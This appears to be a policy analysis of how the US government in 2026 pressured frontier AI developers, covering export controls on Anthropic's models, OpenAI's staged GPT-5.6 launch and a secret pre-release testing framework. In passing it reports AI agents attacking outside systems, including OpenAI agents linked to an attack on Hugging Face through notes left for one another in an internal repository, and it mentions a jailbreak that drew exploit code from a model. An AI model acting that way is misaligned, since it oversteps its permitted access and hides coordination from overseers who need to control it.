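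In the worked example, reporting costs the company 35 and concealing costs 20 on average. Suppose the government could also block the company's main product, which would cost the company 200. If the company believes there is a 15% chance of this when it conceals information, and no chance when it reports, the average cost of concealing rises to 50. Reporting still costs 35, so the company reports. The government doesn't have to carry out the threat, or even state it, as long as the company believes it.

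Threatening to restrict a model's release should work better for getting developers to submit models for testing than for getting them to report incidents. Officials know when a developer refuses to let them test a model before launch, but they may not know about a break-in by one of its AI agents unless the developer reports it.

### The executive order of 2 June

The American program began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A few weeks earlier, the White House had withdrawn a previous version after technology executives had gathered for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The final version cut the government review period from 90 days to 30.

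The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

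The government's access would come with requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, nondisclosure, and protection against theft by insiders. These requirements address developers' main fears about lending out an unreleased model, so developers would risk less by sharing it.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives companies no new rights they can enforce in court. An agency could therefore use another law to block a developer's product even if the developer cooperated fully with the review.

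### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

That happened to Anthropic ten days later. On 9 June it had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for cyberdefense.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed export controls, rules normally used to keep sensitive technology from going abroad, on two of its models. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not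 reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials provided only verbal evidence.

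Talks followed almost daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made several promises in exchange. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited the company's agreement to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's commitments in more detail:

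- earlier and wider government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests
- quick notice to officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and advance copies of its reports on threats
- a "significant compute allocation" and dedicated teams for joint research
- work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry

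These commitments cover what other people do with Anthropic's models. They do not specifically mention attacks by the company's own agents during testing, which Anthropic disclosed about a month later.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

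OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It would send the government the names of proposed customers and get feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", but thought it was the fastest way to a broad release.

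CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 publicly two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given the launch a green light. A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

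The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best model off the market, so refusing would have been a large risk.

### A framework that the public cannot read

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House announced on 3 August that it was complete. An official defended not publishing it by saying unclassified material is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

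Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The companies at the White House meeting, which included Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Officials reportedly asked them to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

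During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit employees' use of it. Nolan thinks this means the developer's own employees. If she is right, taking part would burden frontier developers much more than it appears to, because they use their newest models to write code and do research. Limiting employees' use would also address a real danger, since OpenAI's agents did their damage when one of the models involved was not yet available outside the company.

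The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd gap from a security point of view, because review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

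One explanation for the gap is that the threat has little force against the developers of the strongest open models, most of whom are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the consulting firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The government does have power over American developers of open models, however, and the exclusion gives them a way to avoid review. Some of these developers see the exclusion as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that they believe the government has approved. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

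Outsiders cannot easily tell what developers have submitted since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. There also appears to be no public list of submissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists alignment tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but those are not reviews under the American framework.

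The best evidence that developers still give the US government early access is indirect. In September, the White House asked for American officials to test new models before UK AISI did, which would have made little sense if OpenAI and Anthropic were not sharing those models with the US government. It is unclear whether they did so under the new framework or their older agreements with CAISI.

### What the threat added

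The threat cannot explain why developers began letting the government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been under testing agreements since August 2024, and Anthropic described its new commitments as building on "nearly two years" of earlier work. Anthropic also said it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach in the executive order, which means that work began in April. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut off its models.

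Fear may have influenced some of the cooperation in 2026, since the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. But the 2024 agreements predate that label. The useful comparison is therefore between what the government was getting before 12 June and what it got afterward.

| What the government got | Before the export controls | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Voluntary testing under agreements with CAISI | "Expanded" access from Anthropic; up to 30 days under the framework |
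| Details of safeguards | Anthropic had shared prototypes and classifier scores | Anthropic promised to share new safeguards for independent testing |
| News of jailbreaks and misuse | Testers' own findings and companies' published reports | Anthropic promised quick notice and advance copies of reports |
| Resources for testing | Joint research with the companies | Anthropic promised computing power and dedicated teams |
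| Influence over customers | Developers chose who got early access | Government approved the first customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |

The clearest addition is control over which customers get access. Anthropic had chosen its own Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had run a similar program called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's sources said both companies' partner lists would need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House again replied that participation was voluntary. This control may be useful for security, but officials learn nothing from it about how a model fails.

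The evidence for earlier access is weaker. A 30-day review could give testers more time than they had before, since the agreements with CAISI set no publicly known minimum. But if developers submit nearly finished models, officials will still learn about new abilities only shortly before launch, when a delay is most expensive.

Anthropic's promise to notify officials quickly about jailbreaks is probably the item most likely to give them new information. They had learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's report, and under the new commitment Anthropic should tell them about the next significant one itself. But the company acknowledged that its list mixed existing work with new proposals, so it's difficult to say how much of it the government would have received anyway.

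Officials reviewing GPT-5.6 in June and July also seem to have missed the most important thing happening at OpenAI. Nolan reported that the company's researchers later traced the attack on Hugging Face to notes that its agents began leaving for one another in an internal software repository in early May. There is no public sign that officials learned about this during the review, and OpenAI had not yet understood it either. Reviewing one finished model is a poor way to find out what a developer's other agents are doing.

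The threat led Anthropic to change its product by working with the government on a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

### Why cooperation did not protect Anthropic

Anthropic's experience could discourage other developers from sharing safety information with governments. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and had received approval to deploy it. This account comes from one anonymous source with a reason to defend the company, but Anthropic also said publicly that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the launch.

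The government faces what economists call a commitment problem. Before a launch, officials want access to the model, so they have good reason to promise fair treatment in return. Once they have tested it, they have what they wanted, and a new report or political pressure can make a restriction attractive. A developer that expects this will give the promise little weight.

In the worked example, a company that holds back information sees a 15% chance of losing its product, so holding back costs it 50. If sharing lowers that chance to 5%, sharing costs 45 and the company shares. If sharing lowers it only to 10%, sharing costs 55 and the company holds back. The government therefore gains little by becoming more willing to block models in general. To get the company in this example to share, it has to make the chance of losing the product more than 7.5 percentage points lower if the company shares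 than if it holds back.

Several of the administration's actions make the difference look small. When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the license requirements later and to revise the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot point out when officials break it. The White House also insists that it grants no permission, so a company cannot hold the government to an approval that officially does not exist. A formal license would be more burdensome, but a company could defend it in court.

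CAISI could not make a reliable promise on the government's behalf either, because the head of its department signed the letter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Developers may still cooperate under the threat of a restriction. Anthropic promised more access after the restriction, and OpenAI gave the government what it asked for. Both could see that a company that refused might fare even worse. But as in the Pentagon dispute, fear may lead a developer to share mainly what will reassure officials.

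### Security or leverage

Officials had a serious case for acting. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. If someone had found a reliable way around those safeguards, hostile intelligence services could have used it within hours. According to Axios, the administration also maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, and it worried that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed out that the government had resolved the matter in two weeks.

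Anthropic replied that, in its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the controls.

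The government could still reasonably have worried that one successful jailbreak would lead to a worse one. That worry would justify a short pause better than a worldwide ban with no stated way to end it.

Critics suspect that the real motive was to gain power over a company the administration disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and argued that Anthropic's poor relations with the government made it hard to tell whether safety was the reason. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warned that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor his family had invested in. The center is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but it conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

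OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge. The administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI but still limited GPT-5.6 because, a source told Axios, the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and a delay of about two weeks, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties after its launch. The difference may reflect hostility, or only that Anthropic's model was already in use when the report arrived. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, and this uncertainty is a weakness in the arrangement because developers who can't tell whether officials restrict models for security or political reasons don't know which information will protect them from restrictions.

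The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If a court ruled against the government in such a case, developers would have less reason to fear this threat, though officials have other threats available.

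### The case for a process set in law

On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria the department had used, whether other models with similar abilities faced the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had shown the company the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem before imposing the controls. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and possibly give Congress a way to overrule the decision.

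Rules like these would make cooperation more valuable to developers. A government can promise to give notice except in an emergency, to show its evidence, and to lift a restriction once the company has fixed the fault. No government can or should promise to leave a model alone whatever it learns later, but Congress could bar officials from banning a model over a flaw that the developer reported promptly and is repairing, unless the danger is immediate. In the worked example, that could cut the chance of losing the product after sharing from 10% to 5%.

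Both sides would also need to agree on which flaws are serious. Anthropic has started drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. The companies have an interest in a scale that rates most flaws as minor, so the government would have to test it independently before relying on it.

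The strongest objection to a statute is that it would make an improvised power permanent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already considers the framework a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's policies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned in July that the United States could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down while Chinese companies released comparable models. A slow legal process could add to those delays.

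Even if Congress passes no licensing law, the Commerce Department can still restrict models. It has already removed one by sending a letter, and the executive order does not prevent it from doing so again. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models, so that the public can question its decisions. Developers might trust such an agency more than a secret framework, provided that other departments could not overrule it at will.
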